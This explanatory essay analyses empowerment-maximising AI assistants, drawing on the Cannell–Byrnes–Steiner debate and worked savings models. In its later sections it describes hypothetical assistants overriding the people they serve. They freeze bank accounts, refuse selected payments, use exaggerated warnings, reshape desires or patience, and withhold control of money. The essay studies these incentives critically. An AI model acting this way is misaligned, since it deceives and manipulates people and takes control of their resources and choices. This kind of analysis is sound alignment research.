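# Empowerment as an objective for AI assistants, and why it favours accumulating resources

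## What is an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment?

Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent's possible actions can influence what happens later. An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment is an AI system that chooses its actions to make that person's empowerment as large as possible. It does not need to find out what the person wants. For example, a household robot with no information about whether its owner plans to cook, sleep or go out can still clear the hallway and unlock the front door, so that the owner can do more.

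Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their survey *Empowerment*, present empowerment as a way to measure preparedness. They ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open and without comparing how their lives might go with and without one. They would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than in prison. Salge and colleagues attribute all these ordinary preferences to preparedness.

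### Origin and definition

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), which was not about assistants. Engineers who build adaptive systems usually write a new utility function (a rule that scores situations as better or worse) for every task, and the three wanted one that would work for any animal or machine. Their companion paper *Empowerment*, from the same year, starts with the examples of sugar around a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees, and money in a person's bank account. Each is good for only one kind of creature, but each gives that creature more possible courses of action. Players of the board game Othello had similarly found that a player with more available moves is on average better off. Both papers summarise the advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

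To measure options they borrowed Claude Shannon's theory of communication. In that theory a sender transmits a signal, a receiver gets a possibly different signal, and the channel between them is a table of probabilities: for each signal sent, how likely is each signal received? Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's actions as the signal sent and the later situation as the signal received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

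*E* = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

*A* is a sequence of *n* actions that the agent chooses in advance and does not adjust along the way. *S* is the state *n* steps later. *p*(*a*) is a probability distribution over the possible sequences, giving how often the agent would try each one. *I*(*A*; *S*) is mutual information, the average amount an observer learns about the actions from seeing the later state. It equals *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S*|*A*), where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the actions lead to many different states. Subtracting the second removes the variety due to chance, which would remain even if one knew the actions.

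Empowerment is a maximum over every distribution of actions, so it depends on what the agent could do and how the world responds, rather than on what the agent usually does.

For example, a person whose light switch reliably turns a lamp on and off has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. If faulty wiring makes the lamp come on at random, they have 0 bits, however often they press the switch. If the lamp matches the switch nine times in ten, they have only about 0.53 bits, because empowerment depends on how reliably the person's actions work as well as on how many actions they can choose from.

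In the original 2005 definition, the channel ends at the agent's own sensor, so only influence the agent can perceive counts. Later work often ends it at the state of the world. Jacob Cannell's online essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* explains the change with the example of a world made of text, where a command that only echoes the agent's output back would score close to the maximum while changing nothing. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps both ideas, with a channel from actions to the future state and a "sensor" that selects which parts of the state count.

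### Counting reachable states

In a world without chance, each sequence of actions has exactly one outcome, so *H*(*S*|*A*) is zero and empowerment is the largest possible value of *H*(*S*). Entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely, and for *N* equally likely outcomes it is log₂ *N*. Empowerment is therefore the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent could reach within the given time.

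If a person can reach any of four rooms in the next minute, these four reachable states give log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If a locked door cuts off two of the rooms, log₂ 2 = 1 bit remains. An assistant that unlocks the door raises the person's empowerment by 1 bit, even if the person never goes through it. Because empowerment is logarithmic in the number of reachable states, doubling that number adds one bit, while adding a fifth room to the original four adds only about a third of a bit.

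In a slightly richer case from Klyubin and colleagues, an agent on an endless square grid can step to one of four neighbouring cells or stand still. In *n* steps it can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells, which is 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 61 after five. Its five-step empowerment is therefore 5.93 bits. A box that the agent cannot move blocks some paths, and empowerment beside it falls as low as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the box's final position also counts as part of the outcome. The pushable box adds nothing if the agent's sensor does not register it.

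So the number depends on which differences between states the designer counts, and it does not measure which states are worth having. A room the person loves adds as much as one they hate. When actions have random outcomes, counting states is not enough, and researchers compute the capacity with an iterative procedure called the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) assumes deterministic outcomes but still has to estimate the count from a sample of action sequences.

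### From an agent's own options to someone else's

So far, the agent that acts has also been the agent whose options count. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) separates the two. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell robots not to harm people, to obey them and to preserve themselves. Salge and Polani object that these rules depend on words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute, and they look for quantities that a machine could compute instead. In place of the first law they propose human empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to what the person later perceives. The formula is unchanged, but the robot now does the maximising, as part of the environment in which the person acts.

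In the simplest version, the robot predicts the state each available action would lead to, computes the person's empowerment in that state, and takes the action with the highest value. Salge and Polani simulated a room in which a laser beam stops a person from passing but does not damage the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot blocked the beam, because the person could then get past. It was low when the robot stood right next to the person and got in the way. Blocking the beam was an advantage only when the person was near enough to cross. Nobody had programmed a goal of crossing or told the robot that the person had one.

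The main attraction of this objective is that the assistant does not have to work out what the person wants. The more usual approach is to infer people's goals from their behaviour and then pursue those goals for them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) explains that this is hard because people act against their own stated goals, do not always know their goals, and change them, and a system that optimises a slightly wrong account of those goals can do serious damage. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also avoids relying on learning a person's actual goals, although it replaces channel capacity with a measure of how many possible goals the person can attain. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the approach to language models, for a kind of assistance that does not "even try to infer" the human's goal.

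Cannell also argues that wealth, health, knowledge and influence are useful for nearly any long-term aim, so a safe AI system only has to empower people and does not need a detailed model of human values. He expects the values that differ most from empowerment to be most likely to drift. Building those values into a powerful system now, perhaps in a mistaken form, could therefore be disastrous, whereas a person with more options can change their mind later.

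The approach still needs assumptions about people. Salge and Polani note that the robot must recognise the person, know which actions are open to them and how they perceive the world, and predict what those actions lead to. They do not offer the measure as a complete ethics for robots. In their survey, Salge and colleagues also state that a system that maximises empowerment will not seek out the state a person wants if that state is not a highly empowered one. This limit matters little for a robot that decides where to stand, but it matters more as the assistant takes on decisions in which the person's aim conflicts with keeping their options open.

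### How far ahead, and with what weight

Any such assistant needs a planning horizon, which is how far into the future it counts consequences. Salge and Polani call it the central free parameter of the calculation, and it can change behaviour completely. In the Quanta Magazine interview *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge described a computer-game companion that looked only a few steps ahead. A player with ten health points could lose eight or nine and still make every move within that window, so the companion ignored the loss and sometimes shot the player. Salge's team fixed this by making lost health reduce the player's abilities at once. He said a longer horizon would also have worked, because spare health points matter later.

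Long horizons take a lot of computation. An agent with five possible actions has 5ⁿ sequences of length *n*, or nearly ten million for ten steps. Salge and Polani therefore think their method is best suited to short-term matters, such as not standing in the way. They say it would need a far longer horizon to deal with restrictions that people accept now for later benefits, as in environmental policy.

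A discount factor, written γ (gamma), reduces the weight of the future gradually, whereas a horizon cuts it off sharply. It is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next period relative to this one, so something *t* periods away has weight γᵗ. Economists more often express the same preference as a discount rate *r*, where γ = 1/(1 + *r*). At a rate of 5 per cent a year, γ is about 0.95 and a benefit ten years away counts for 61 per cent of its full value. At 1 per cent, it counts for about 91 per cent. A patient person or assistant has a high discount factor and a low discount rate. How someone weighs sooner against later benefits is called time preference.

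Published objectives differ in which future dates they count. The 2005 definition uses a single date, *n* steps from now. *AvE* (2020), which applies empowerment to assistance, also uses the state at a single time *T*, chosen by the designer. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* sums a value for every date *t*, weighted by γᵗ. Each value measures effective empowerment, a variant based on the influence of the actions a person actually tends to take. It concerns a state a random number of steps after *t*, and a γ closer to 1 also makes longer gaps more likely.

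Whether an assistant maximises empowerment on one date or its sum over several dates can reverse a decision. Suppose a person can reach four rooms of a house each day, which is 2 bits. The assistant could arrange building work that closes two of the rooms on days 1 and 2 and leaves eight rooms open on days 3, 4 and 5. The daily values would be 1, 1, 3, 3 and 3 bits, compared with 2 bits every day without the work. Day 1 has full weight in the sum.

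| How the assistant scores the future | No building work | Building work |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 only | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Day 5 only | 2 bits | 3 bits |
| Sum over five days, γ = 0.9 | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Sum over five days, γ = 0.8 | 6.7 | 6.5 |

An assistant that scores only the person's empowerment on day 5 orders the work, and would do so even if the person had to spend the first four days shut in a single room. An assistant that uses the discounted sum also counts the early days, so it orders the work only if it gives later days enough weight, which here means a γ above roughly 0.85.

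### Having an option and exercising it

Under either way of scoring the future, empowerment at any one date measures what an agent could do, not what it does. Klyubin and colleagues say this explicitly in both of their 2005 papers. Salge and Polani illustrate it with a cliff. An agent that maximises its own empowerment may favour a spot from which it could jump off, because the jump gives it one more option. It will not jump, because being broken or facing a long climb at the bottom would lower its empowerment.

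Money works in a similar way, and it was one of Klyubin and colleagues' examples of what empowerment captures. Suppose a person has a banknote at noon, and by evening it could have become a lunch, a book or a train ticket, or still be in their pocket. If nothing else counts, those are four reachable states, or 2 bits. Once the person has paid for lunch, only one of the four is left, and empowerment falls to 0 bits. The lunch may have been exactly what the person wanted, but the formula has no term for enjoying it. Walking into the kitchen causes no such drop, because the person can walk out again and still has all four rooms to choose from.

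## Why would it save resources instead of letting them be spent?

An assistant that maximises empowerment has a reason to keep the banknote in the person's pocket, because paying for lunch would lower the person's score and the meal would add nothing back. The same reasoning covers much of what people do for pleasure. In steps, it is:

1. Resources such as money, time and health widen what a person can do later.
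2. Spending on enjoyment uses up resources and gives the person no new options in return.
3. The assistant's objective scores the person's later options and gives enjoyment no score.
4. Spending on enjoyment therefore always lowers the assistant's score.

Supporters of empowerment accept that resources widen options, since Klyubin and colleagues gave money in a bank account as a typical example. Enjoyment has no score by definition. The claim that spending on enjoyment brings no new options is the most open to dispute, because people often get more from such spending than momentary pleasure.

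The resources in this argument belong to the person being assisted. Cannell worries about AI systems that gather power for themselves, and he proposes an assistant that gathers it for people instead. The accumulation argument applies to that assistant when it works as designed.

### The objection and Cannell's concession

In a comment on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Charlie Steiner objected that an AI that only aims to make him powerful has no interest in what he might use the power for, and even has a reason to oppose those uses, because they would reduce his power. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the same point in another comment, doubting that an AI devoted to humanity's empowerment would be good, since it would want him to "accumulate resources but not spend them".

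Byrnes developed the argument in a longer essay, *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), which includes Cannell's replies. He distinguishes the things people want for their own sake, such as truth, beauty, friendship, love, fun and kittens, from power, which they want as a means of getting those things. He uses "power" broadly to include money, health, knowledge and influence. If an AI maximises people's empowerment, its goal matches theirs while they gather these means, but no longer does when they "cash in" the means for the things they wanted all along.

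Cannell largely agreed. He replied to Byrnes that "long-termism favors saving/investing over spending", and told another commenter that an agent devoted purely to people's empowerment would always choose their long-term power over a short-term pleasure, such as a $100 meal. He added that people face the same conflict whenever they decide whether to spend or save. He said he put "almost" in his title because empowerment stands in only for the long-term part of what people value.

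Cannell and Byrnes agree that the objective favours saving resources over spending them, but disagree about how much that matters. Cannell thinks the short-term part of human values is fairly easy to model separately, which would leave empowerment to handle the harder, long-term part. Byrnes thinks the things people buy with their power are "the whole value of the future", so an objective that leaves them out misses the purpose of having power.

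### A simple savings model

A small model makes it possible to compare the assistant's ideal level of spending with a person's. Suppose that a person has wealth *W*, with no income and no interest. In each period they can spend some of it on things that they enjoy and that leave nothing behind, and the rest carries over. Suppose also that their empowerment at the start of each period is log₂ *W*, so that a person with $1,024 has 10 bits and a person with $512 has 9. The assistant adds up the person's empowerment over all periods, using the discount factor γ:

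log₂ *W*₀ + γ log₂ *W*₁ + γ² log₂ *W*₂ + …

A dollar that the person spends in the first period reduces *W*₁, *W*₂ and every later amount, and it increases no term in the score. The assistant's score is therefore highest if the person never spends anything, for every γ above 0. A low γ gives the later losses less weight but adds no gain to offset them. If γ = 0, nothing after the present counts, so spending doesn't change the score.

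The person's own view of the same money is different. Suppose that they use the same discount factor, but value what they spend rather than what they hold, and that the value of spending *c* in one period is log *c*. The logarithm means that each extra dollar adds less than the one before, so that a second dinner on the same evening is worth less than the first. The person wants to make this sum as large as possible:

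log *c*₀ + γ log *c*₁ + γ² log *c*₂ + …

Economists call this the cake-eating problem, in which a person has a cake of fixed size and must decide how much to eat each day. QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I*, part of an online economics course, sets it up this way, and its only restriction is that the person can't eat more cake than remains. The person has a reason to eat early, because later enjoyment counts for less, but also a reason to save some cake, because the last slices of a large meal add little.

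Fedor Iskhakov, of the Australian National University, solves the logarithmic case in his lecture notes. Let *V*(*W*) be the highest total that a person can get from wealth *W*, and suppose that it has the form *A* + *B* log *W*, where *A* and *B* are constants. In each period the person chooses *c* to maximise log *c* + γ*V*(*W* − *c*). At the best choice, one more dollar is worth as much spent as saved:

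1/*c* = γ*B*/(*W* − *c*), which gives *c* = *W*/(1 + γ*B*)

Putting this back into the equation for *V* shows that *B* = 1 + γ*B*, and therefore *B* = 1/(1 − γ). The person's best spending is then

*c* = (1 − γ)*W*

In each period they spend the fraction 1 − γ of whatever they have. At γ = 0.95 that is 5 per cent.

| Discount factor γ | Share of wealth the person spends each period | Share that maximises the assistant's score | Assistant's loss if the person spends 5% once |
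|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0.07 bits |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0.30 bits |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0% | 1.41 bits |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0% | 7.33 bits |

The last column shows the drop in the discounted sum. Spending 5 per cent of one's wealth just once lowers empowerment by about 0.074 bits in every later period, and a more patient assistant gives those later periods more weight.

The person and the assistant behave differently because the person's objective uses the logarithm of the money spent, while the assistant's uses the logarithm of the money that is left. They have the same discount factor, so discounting doesn't explain the difference. Cannell suggests giving the assistant a human discount rate, but in this model the assistant spends nothing at any discount factor above 0.

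The gap becomes large over time. A person with $100,000 and a γ of 0.95 per year spends $5,000 in the first year and $4,750 in the second. After twenty years, they have spent about $64,200 on things they enjoyed and have about $35,800 left. Under the plan that maximises the assistant's score, they spend nothing and still have the full $100,000.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The figure of 5 per cent depends on the logarithm. QuantEcon's *Cake Eating* gives the solution for people who differ in how quickly extra spending loses its value. If σ measures that speed, a person spends the fraction 1 − γ^(1/σ) of their wealth in each period, and the logarithmic case is σ = 1. With γ still at 0.95, a person with σ = 2 spends about 2.5 per cent a year, because they have a stronger wish to spread their enjoyment evenly over time. A person with σ = 0.5 spends about 9.8 per cent. Anyone with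 a γ below 1 spends some of their wealth in each period, while the assistant spends nothing in every case.

The assistant's answer does not depend on the logarithm either. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* notes that a person's power in bits could plausibly rise in direct proportion to their money, if the money can pay other people to make independent choices on their behalf. Suppose each helper costs $100 and makes one yes-or-no choice for the person. Ten helpers can produce 2¹⁰ combinations of choices, which is 10 bits, and twenty can produce 20 bits. $100,000 then gives the person 1,000 bits, and spending 5 per cent of it reduces their power by 50 bits in every later period. Under the logarithmic rule, the same spending reduces it by 0.074 bits. The logarithm is therefore a mild assumption, since it makes a large fortune only slightly more empowering than a moderate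 one, and the assistant's best plan is still to spend nothing.

The result requires only that more money always means more options. If options stopped increasing above some level of wealth, say because the person could already afford everything on sale, spending the excess would neither lower nor raise the assistant's score, so the assistant would have no reason to help a very rich person enjoy their money.

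Interest strengthens the incentive to save, because spending a dollar also means losing the interest it would have earned. The person in the model still spends 5 per cent of their savings a year if those savings earn a steady return. At a return of 7 per cent, their $100,000 grows to about $139,000 in twenty years, during which they spend about $117,000. Without the spending, it grows to about $387,000. A person can therefore get richer every year while spending far more than such an assistant would have them spend.

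### A "later" that never comes

An assistant that always aims to increase people's later power has a reason to stop them from spending the power they have now. Byrnes explains in a footnote to his essay that the two can conflict, because a person who has power now can choose to have less of it later, for example by spending their money or jumping off a cliff. The assistant's reason to prevent such choices today will still apply tomorrow, so, as Byrnes puts it, "the 'later' never arrives".

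Cannell imagined two stages. First the AI builds up people's power and hands it over to them, and then the people, now far more capable, spend it on whatever they value. Byrnes agreed that this would be an excellent outcome, but he doubted that an AI with this objective would let the second stage happen, since it could foresee the spending while it could still prevent it.

Cannell replied that the AI could be built to maximise people's empowerment at a fixed date. Suppose it becomes possible to copy human minds into computers in 2048, and people have built an AI to maximise their empowerment in that year. The AI would be indifferent to how they spend their power in 2049. Byrnes accepted that an AI with this unchanging goal would not have the problem he had described.

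In the savings model, a fixed date means that only the person's wealth in 2048 counts. Spending in 2049 doesn't affect the assistant's score, but a holiday in 2040 still lowers it. The fixed date eventually ends the saving, but until then it rules out any enjoyment that costs money. That might be tolerable for a young person if the date were two years away, but for someone who may not live to see the date, it would mean saving for the rest of their life.

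### Spending that buys other options

The spending discussed so far leaves nothing behind, but much real spending, such as on courses, medicine, tools and train fares, often leaves people able to do more than before. Food and rent also support empowerment. Cannell points out that a person who is about to die has almost no empowerment, so an assistant that maximises it will pay for whatever keeps the person alive and well.

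Cannell extends this to much of what people do for fun. He argues that spending money on an evening with friends mostly converts financial power into social power. Another commenter gave the example of tourists on a deep-sea submarine trip, who can do very little while they are down there. Cannell replied that they come back with knowledge and a story to share. In a comment on the essay *Questions about Value Lock-in, Paternalism, and Empowerment*, he accepts that people sometimes want to spend some of their options, but he expects most such spending to be closer to converting one form of power into another. He gives no figures for how much spending is of this kind.

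The savings model can include spending that converts money into other resources. Suppose that a person has money *M* and a second resource *K*, which stands for skills, health and friendships, and that their empowerment is log₂ *M* + log₂ *K*. If they have $10,000 and spend $1,000, they lose about 0.15 bits from the money term. If the $1,000 goes on a language course that raises *K* by 20 per cent, they also gain about 0.26 bits, so the assistant has a reason to sign them up. The course must raise *K* by about 11 per cent to break even. If the $1,000 goes on a magnificent dinner that they eat alone, *K* does not change and they lose the full 0.15 bits.

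Cannell concedes that eating an expensive meal at home alone is a true example of giving up long-term power for short-term pleasure. He thinks such cases would matter less to people who lived as software, since they could have nearly any pleasure at any time for free, but this doesn't solve the problem for people who have to pay for such meals now.

Conversion therefore weakens the claim that spending on enjoyment is always a loss, but it does not give enjoyment itself any value in the assistant's score. Suppose the person can take their friends to a restaurant that costs $50 or one that costs $200, and both evenings would benefit the friendships equally. The assistant's score is higher with the cheaper restaurant, however much better the food is at the other one. If an evening with a dull but influential acquaintance would give the person more options than an evening with an old friend,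 the score is higher with the acquaintance. The person gets pleasures only when they also bring useful options, and only in the cheapest form that brings those options.

Cannell's reply to this kind of worry is that fun and power are closely connected. Much of what people find fun, such as popular video games, seems to him related to empowerment, and he is not convinced that an assistant would have any reason to cut back on moderate fun. Byrnes agrees that the two are connected, but argues that people want fun as an end in itself, even if evolution gave them that desire because fun tended to make their ancestors more capable. He then appeals to Goodhart's law, the observation that a stand-in measure stops tracking what it stands for once someone tries hard to maximise it. Fun, beauty and friendship usually go along with power in ordinary life, but an AI that was very good at maximising power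 would find the cases where they conflict with power, and would choose power.

Byrnes has the stronger argument, at least for a very capable assistant. A weak assistant can think of only a few plans, and many of those will serve both fun and power. A more capable one can compare many more plans and is more likely to find one that gives up a little fun for a little more power. Neither of them offers data on how often this would happen in practice.

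### When the person would save anyway

An incentive to save is not always a fault in an assistant. In any single year, the person with a γ of 0.95 wants to keep 95 per cent of their wealth, so they and the assistant agree about nearly all of it. Many people also save less than they would like. Cannell suggests that such an assistant would steer people away from gambling and bad investments and encourage them to manage their money prudently. Someone who asked for help with their savings would probably welcome that.

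Empowerment agrees most closely with what a person wants when they are saving for a later purpose or want a reserve in case something goes wrong. Nobody knows in advance whether they will need money for a lost job, an illness or a broken boiler, and a reserve is valuable because it lets them respond to any of these. Empowerment captures this kind of value well, and it is what Salge and colleagues meant by preparedness. An assistant that protected a person's emergency fund would be doing what most people would want.

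Saving for a purpose is different, because the person and the assistant agree only until it is time to spend the money. Suppose that someone puts money aside for three years to travel round the world. While they are saving, the assistant has every reason to help. When they buy the tickets, their empowerment drops, apart from whatever the journey adds in knowledge and friends, so the assistant has a reason to object. The person always meant to spend the money, but the assistant helped them save only because having it increased their empowerment.

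The same difference appears if the person in the model knows that they have twenty years left and does not want to leave anything behind. With a γ of 0.95, they now spend about 7.8 per cent of their wealth in the first year. The share rises to about 12.5 per cent when ten years remain and to 100 per cent in the last year. An assistant that adds up the person's empowerment at the start of each year still scores highest if they spend nothing for the first nineteen. In the twentieth year, they can spend the $100,000 without lowering that score, because there is no later year to count.

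## How could it keep the person from spending?

In the savings model, the assistant's score is highest if the person never spends anything on enjoyment. But the person owns the money and plans to spend some of it, so the assistant can only raise its score by affecting what the person does. It could block the spending, talk the person out of it, change what the person wants, or keep the money under its own control. The empowerment objective penalizes these methods to very different degrees.

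### Blocking the spending

Blocking the person from spending reduces their empowerment in the present period, because being able to spend is itself an option. Suppose a person is about to spend 20 per cent of their wealth on a holiday that leaves them with no lasting asset, and the assistant can freeze their bank account until the offer expires. While the account is open, the person can take the holiday or keep the money, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment in the present period, and freezing the account reduces this to 0 bits. The savings model counted only the empowerment that comes from wealth, so this bit is additional.

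If the assistant lets the person go, they have 80 per cent of their wealth left, and their empowerment is 0.32 bits lower in every later period. The discounted total of those losses is 0.32 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …), which equals 0.32 × γ/(1 − γ). Blocking therefore raises the assistant's score when

0.32 × γ/(1 − γ) > 1

The assistant freezes the account for any γ above about 0.76. With a γ of 0.7, it would lose 0.75 bits from the holiday and 1 bit from freezing the account, so it leaves the account open. With a γ of 0.95, it would lose 6.1 bits from the holiday, so it freezes the account.

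The threshold stays the same if the person wants to spend 20 per cent in every period and the assistant has to keep the account frozen for ever. The assistant then gives up 1 bit in each period, and each purchase it prevents saves 0.32 bits in every later period.

Only a more patient assistant would block smaller purchases. It would block a purchase of 5 per cent of the person's wealth only if its γ were above about 0.93, and a purchase of 1 per cent only if its γ were above about 0.986. An assistant with a γ of 0.95 would block any single purchase above about 3.6 per cent, which is $3,600 for someone with $100,000. A person with the same γ and the same wealth wants to spend $5,000 in the first year, but the assistant would stop them from spending it all on one trip.

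Blocking purchases lowers the empowerment score more when it removes more options. If the account could pay for any one of 1,023 purchases or stay untouched, freezing it would lower the score by 10 bits, and the assistant would need a γ above about 0.97 for the freeze to be worthwhile. The assistant could instead refuse only the payment for the holiday, which leaves 1,023 of the 1,024 outcomes and lowers the score by about 0.0014 bits. If the person then keeps the money, refusing the payment raises the total score even for an assistant that gives the future very little weight. The person's intentions do not affect the score, so blocking the one purchase they want lowers it no more than blocking one they would never have made.

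If an assistant counts only a person's empowerment at one future date, such as 2048, it can freeze their account in 2040 without lowering its score at all, as long as it unfreezes the account in time. Some people would welcome a freeze, for example if they were trying to give up gambling, but the assistant has the same reason to impose one whether or not they ask for it.

### Talking the person out of it

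Persuasion removes no options. If the assistant convinces the person to cancel the holiday, the account stays open and they could still book the trip. They keep their 1 bit in the present period and avoid losing 0.32 bits in each later one. In this model, persuasion raises the assistant's score for every γ above 0, so the assistant would argue against the holiday even if its γ were too low to justify freezing the account.

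Some of this would be good advice, since the person may have forgotten that the roof needs repairing and might be glad of the reminder. But the assistant's score depends on whether the person keeps the money, so an exaggerated warning about crime at the resort would raise the score just as much as a true one about the roof. The exaggerated warning would lower the score only if it led the person to make worse decisions later. Channel capacity doesn't depend on what the person believes, although some goal-based measures do.

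Cannell expects an AI of this kind to use some persuasion. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he writes that using "clever words" to influence people towards greater future empowerment seems like "fairly low hanging fruit". He thinks the AI would probably gain more at first by improving its own abilities.

Effective empowerment does penalise persuasion in some cases, because it depends on what the person tends to do. Someone who would book the holiday half the time has 1 bit of influence through that choice, and they lose it if the assistant persuades them always to stay at home. Someone who was certain to book the holiday had 0 bits to begin with, so persuading them to stay at home doesn't reduce their effective empowerment. The variant therefore protects undecided people better than people who know exactly what they want.

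### Changing what the person wants

A lasting change in the person's desires would prevent many purchases, so the assistant would not have to argue against each one. Byrnes raised this possibility in the comments on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He argued that an AI devoted to his empowerment would want him to want to save, and would have no attachment to his particular values that would stop it from brainwashing him.

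Byrnes gave two cases. In one, the AI spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to the person on Tuesday, to use for the rest of their life. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, which makes them better at acquiring resources from Tuesday onwards. Byrnes thinks the first is good and the second is bad, and he did not see how the empowerment formula could treat them differently in the way people would want.

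Channel capacity is the same under both plans if they give the person the same resources, because someone brainwashed into craving power could still spend everything from Tuesday onwards, even though they no longer want to. Brainwashing scores higher if it leaves the person with more.

Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would, almost by definition, be better at making money, so it would do better to earn wealth for the person than to turn them into a more effective earner. This is a good answer about earning, but a person who is hungrier for power also spends less, and the AI's own earnings don't reduce the person's spending.

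In the savings model, the assistant can gain much more by stopping the person from spending than by doubling their wealth. Suppose the person spends 20 per cent of their wealth in every period and the assistant has a γ of 0.95. Doubling their wealth on Monday adds 1 bit to every later period, for a discounted total of 19 bits. Ending their habit of spending adds 0.32 bits after one period, 0.64 after two, 0.97 after three and so on, for a discounted total of about 122 bits. To gain as much by earning, the assistant would have to multiply the person's wealth by about 87 on Monday. It could also do both, and the gains would add together.

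Steiner feared the same outcome as Byrnes. He wrote that the AI would love to persuade or rewrite him into wanting power as an end in itself. He would end up the same whether he started as an ordinary human, a sadist or a being that cared only about making paperclips. Cannell objected that such an AI has no interest in people's values and so no incentive to change their long-term goals. Steiner answered that he was worried about the effect of his goals on the world, which the AI could remove either by changing his goals or by preventing him from acting on them.

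In his longer essay, Byrnes gives an example in which people's own desires would limit their power. Some future system of automated contracts might be a much better basis for cooperation than trust and friendship. An AI that maximised people's power could set up that system and remove their feelings of trust and friendship, which might leave them more empowered. Byrnes wants those feelings to survive anyway.

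Cannell's own essay gives a similar case. He notes that sex uses few resources compared with reproduction, so an AI that aimed to empower only a small group of specific people might try to end reproduction. He thinks this is less likely if the AI aims to empower humanity in general. But raising children can be among the best uses of a parent's money.

### Making the person more patient

Cannell conceded to Steiner that the AI might have an incentive to change a person's discount rate to match its own, but said this would be a long way from turning them into a paperclip maximiser. In the savings model, though, a change in patience is enough to stop nearly all of the person's spending, even if they keep all their tastes.

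In the table, the person spends a fraction 1 − γ of their wealth in each period. Their γ varies, while the assistant's stays at 0.95. The last column gives the discounted total of empowerment that the assistant loses because the person spends at this rate instead of spending nothing.

| Person's γ | Spending in the first year from $100,000 | Assistant's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $20,000 | 122 bits |
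| 0.95 | $5,000 | 28 bits |
| 0.99 | $1,000 | 5.5 bits |
| 0.999 | $100 | 0.5 bits |

The assistant gains by making the person more patient even when the two already have the same γ. Raising the person's γ from 0.95 to 0.99 gains the assistant more than 22 bits, and raising it further gains more. Cannell's concession therefore understates the incentive, because the assistant has no reason to stop once the person is as patient as the assistant. At a γ of 0.999, the person may still love restaurants and travel but is hardly ever willing to pay for them.

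Cannell also expects that people with far more knowledge and time to think would become much more patient on their own. That may be true, and people who became more patient this way might be glad of it. But the assistant's incentive to make a person more patient does not depend on whether they would approve of the change or would have reached it themselves.

### Would the result still be the same person?

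Cannell's other defence is that the AI can't change people too much, because it has to preserve their identity. To work out how much power someone would have in a predicted future, the AI must first find that person there. If it has changed them so much that nobody in that future counts as the same person, their empowerment is close to zero, as it would be if they had died.

Steiner agreed that this would be a reasonable way to build such a system, but noted that existing experiments in simple grid worlds identify an agent only by its inputs and outputs. He objected that identity would then only be a constraint on the AI's search. The AI would look for the most powerful future being that still counted as him by whatever standard it used, even if he disliked the result.

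Steiner is right about how a constraint works. Suppose the designer scores a future person's resemblance to the original from 0 to 100 and counts anyone who scores 90 or more as the same person. A score of 90 then satisfies the constraint as well as 99 does, so the assistant can let the score fall to 90 whenever that raises the person's empowerment. Removing an expensive hobby would be an obvious way to do this.

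It is also hard to say where the limit should be. People often become more careful with money when they have children or take on a mortgage, and nobody thinks they have become someone else. A test that allows such changes would also allow the assistant to cause similar ones, but a stricter test would count ordinary growing up as a loss of identity. A designer could instead forbid changes that the assistant causes by manipulation. That might work better, but it would be a separate rule from the empowerment formula.

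In his replies to Byrnes's longer essay, Cannell comes close to accepting this. He doubts that the AI would delete people's desire for things like fun and friendship, which he says would happen only if it had no model of their short-term wants and too loose an idea of who "humanity" is. He adds that any successful scheme has to limit how much the AI changes people, since otherwise it could absorb them into itself. Other designs face this problem too, but both safeguards he mentions are additions to the empowerment objective, and a designer has to get them right.

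### Who controls the money?

The assistant could also hold the person's money and decide when to release it. How much that money adds to the person's empowerment depends on how the assistant responds to their instructions. They can do as much with it as with money in their own account if the assistant carries out every instruction, but it adds 0 bits if the assistant ignores them all, even if the account is in the person's name.

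To calculate the person's empowerment correctly, the assistant has to predict its own behaviour. If it predicts that it will refuse to pay for a holiday, it should leave the holiday out of the person's options. A designer who entered the account balance as the person's wealth, as the savings model does, would reward the assistant in full for money it never released.

Cannell describes a related flaw in the plain definition of empowerment. Anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency by typing the right strings of characters into a computer, but nobody could feasibly work out what to type. Channel capacity counts every sequence of actions, so a person's measured empowerment is almost as high as if they already had the money. He suggests that a practical measure should count only the states that a real person, with limited ability to calculate, could bring about. Without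 that correction, the assistant could lock the person's savings behind a password it never told them, and their measured empowerment would hardly change.

Another commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* imagined an AI that forces a person to sit in front of a box. The box encrypts everything the person does and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. The person's actions would have enormous influence, but would be unlikely to produce a universe the person liked.

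Cannell's main answer to worries about control is that an AI that truly seeks a person's empowerment would also seek to give them power over the AI itself, and could then hardly stop their goals from affecting the world. A person who can order an assistant to do any one of 1,024 different things gains up to 10 bits of empowerment, so the assistant does have a strong reason to be obedient in general. But refusing a single order reduces the person's empowerment as little as refusing a single payment does, and the assistant gains most by refusing orders that would use up the person's resources. It could therefore follow nearly all instructions and still refuse to pay for the holiday.

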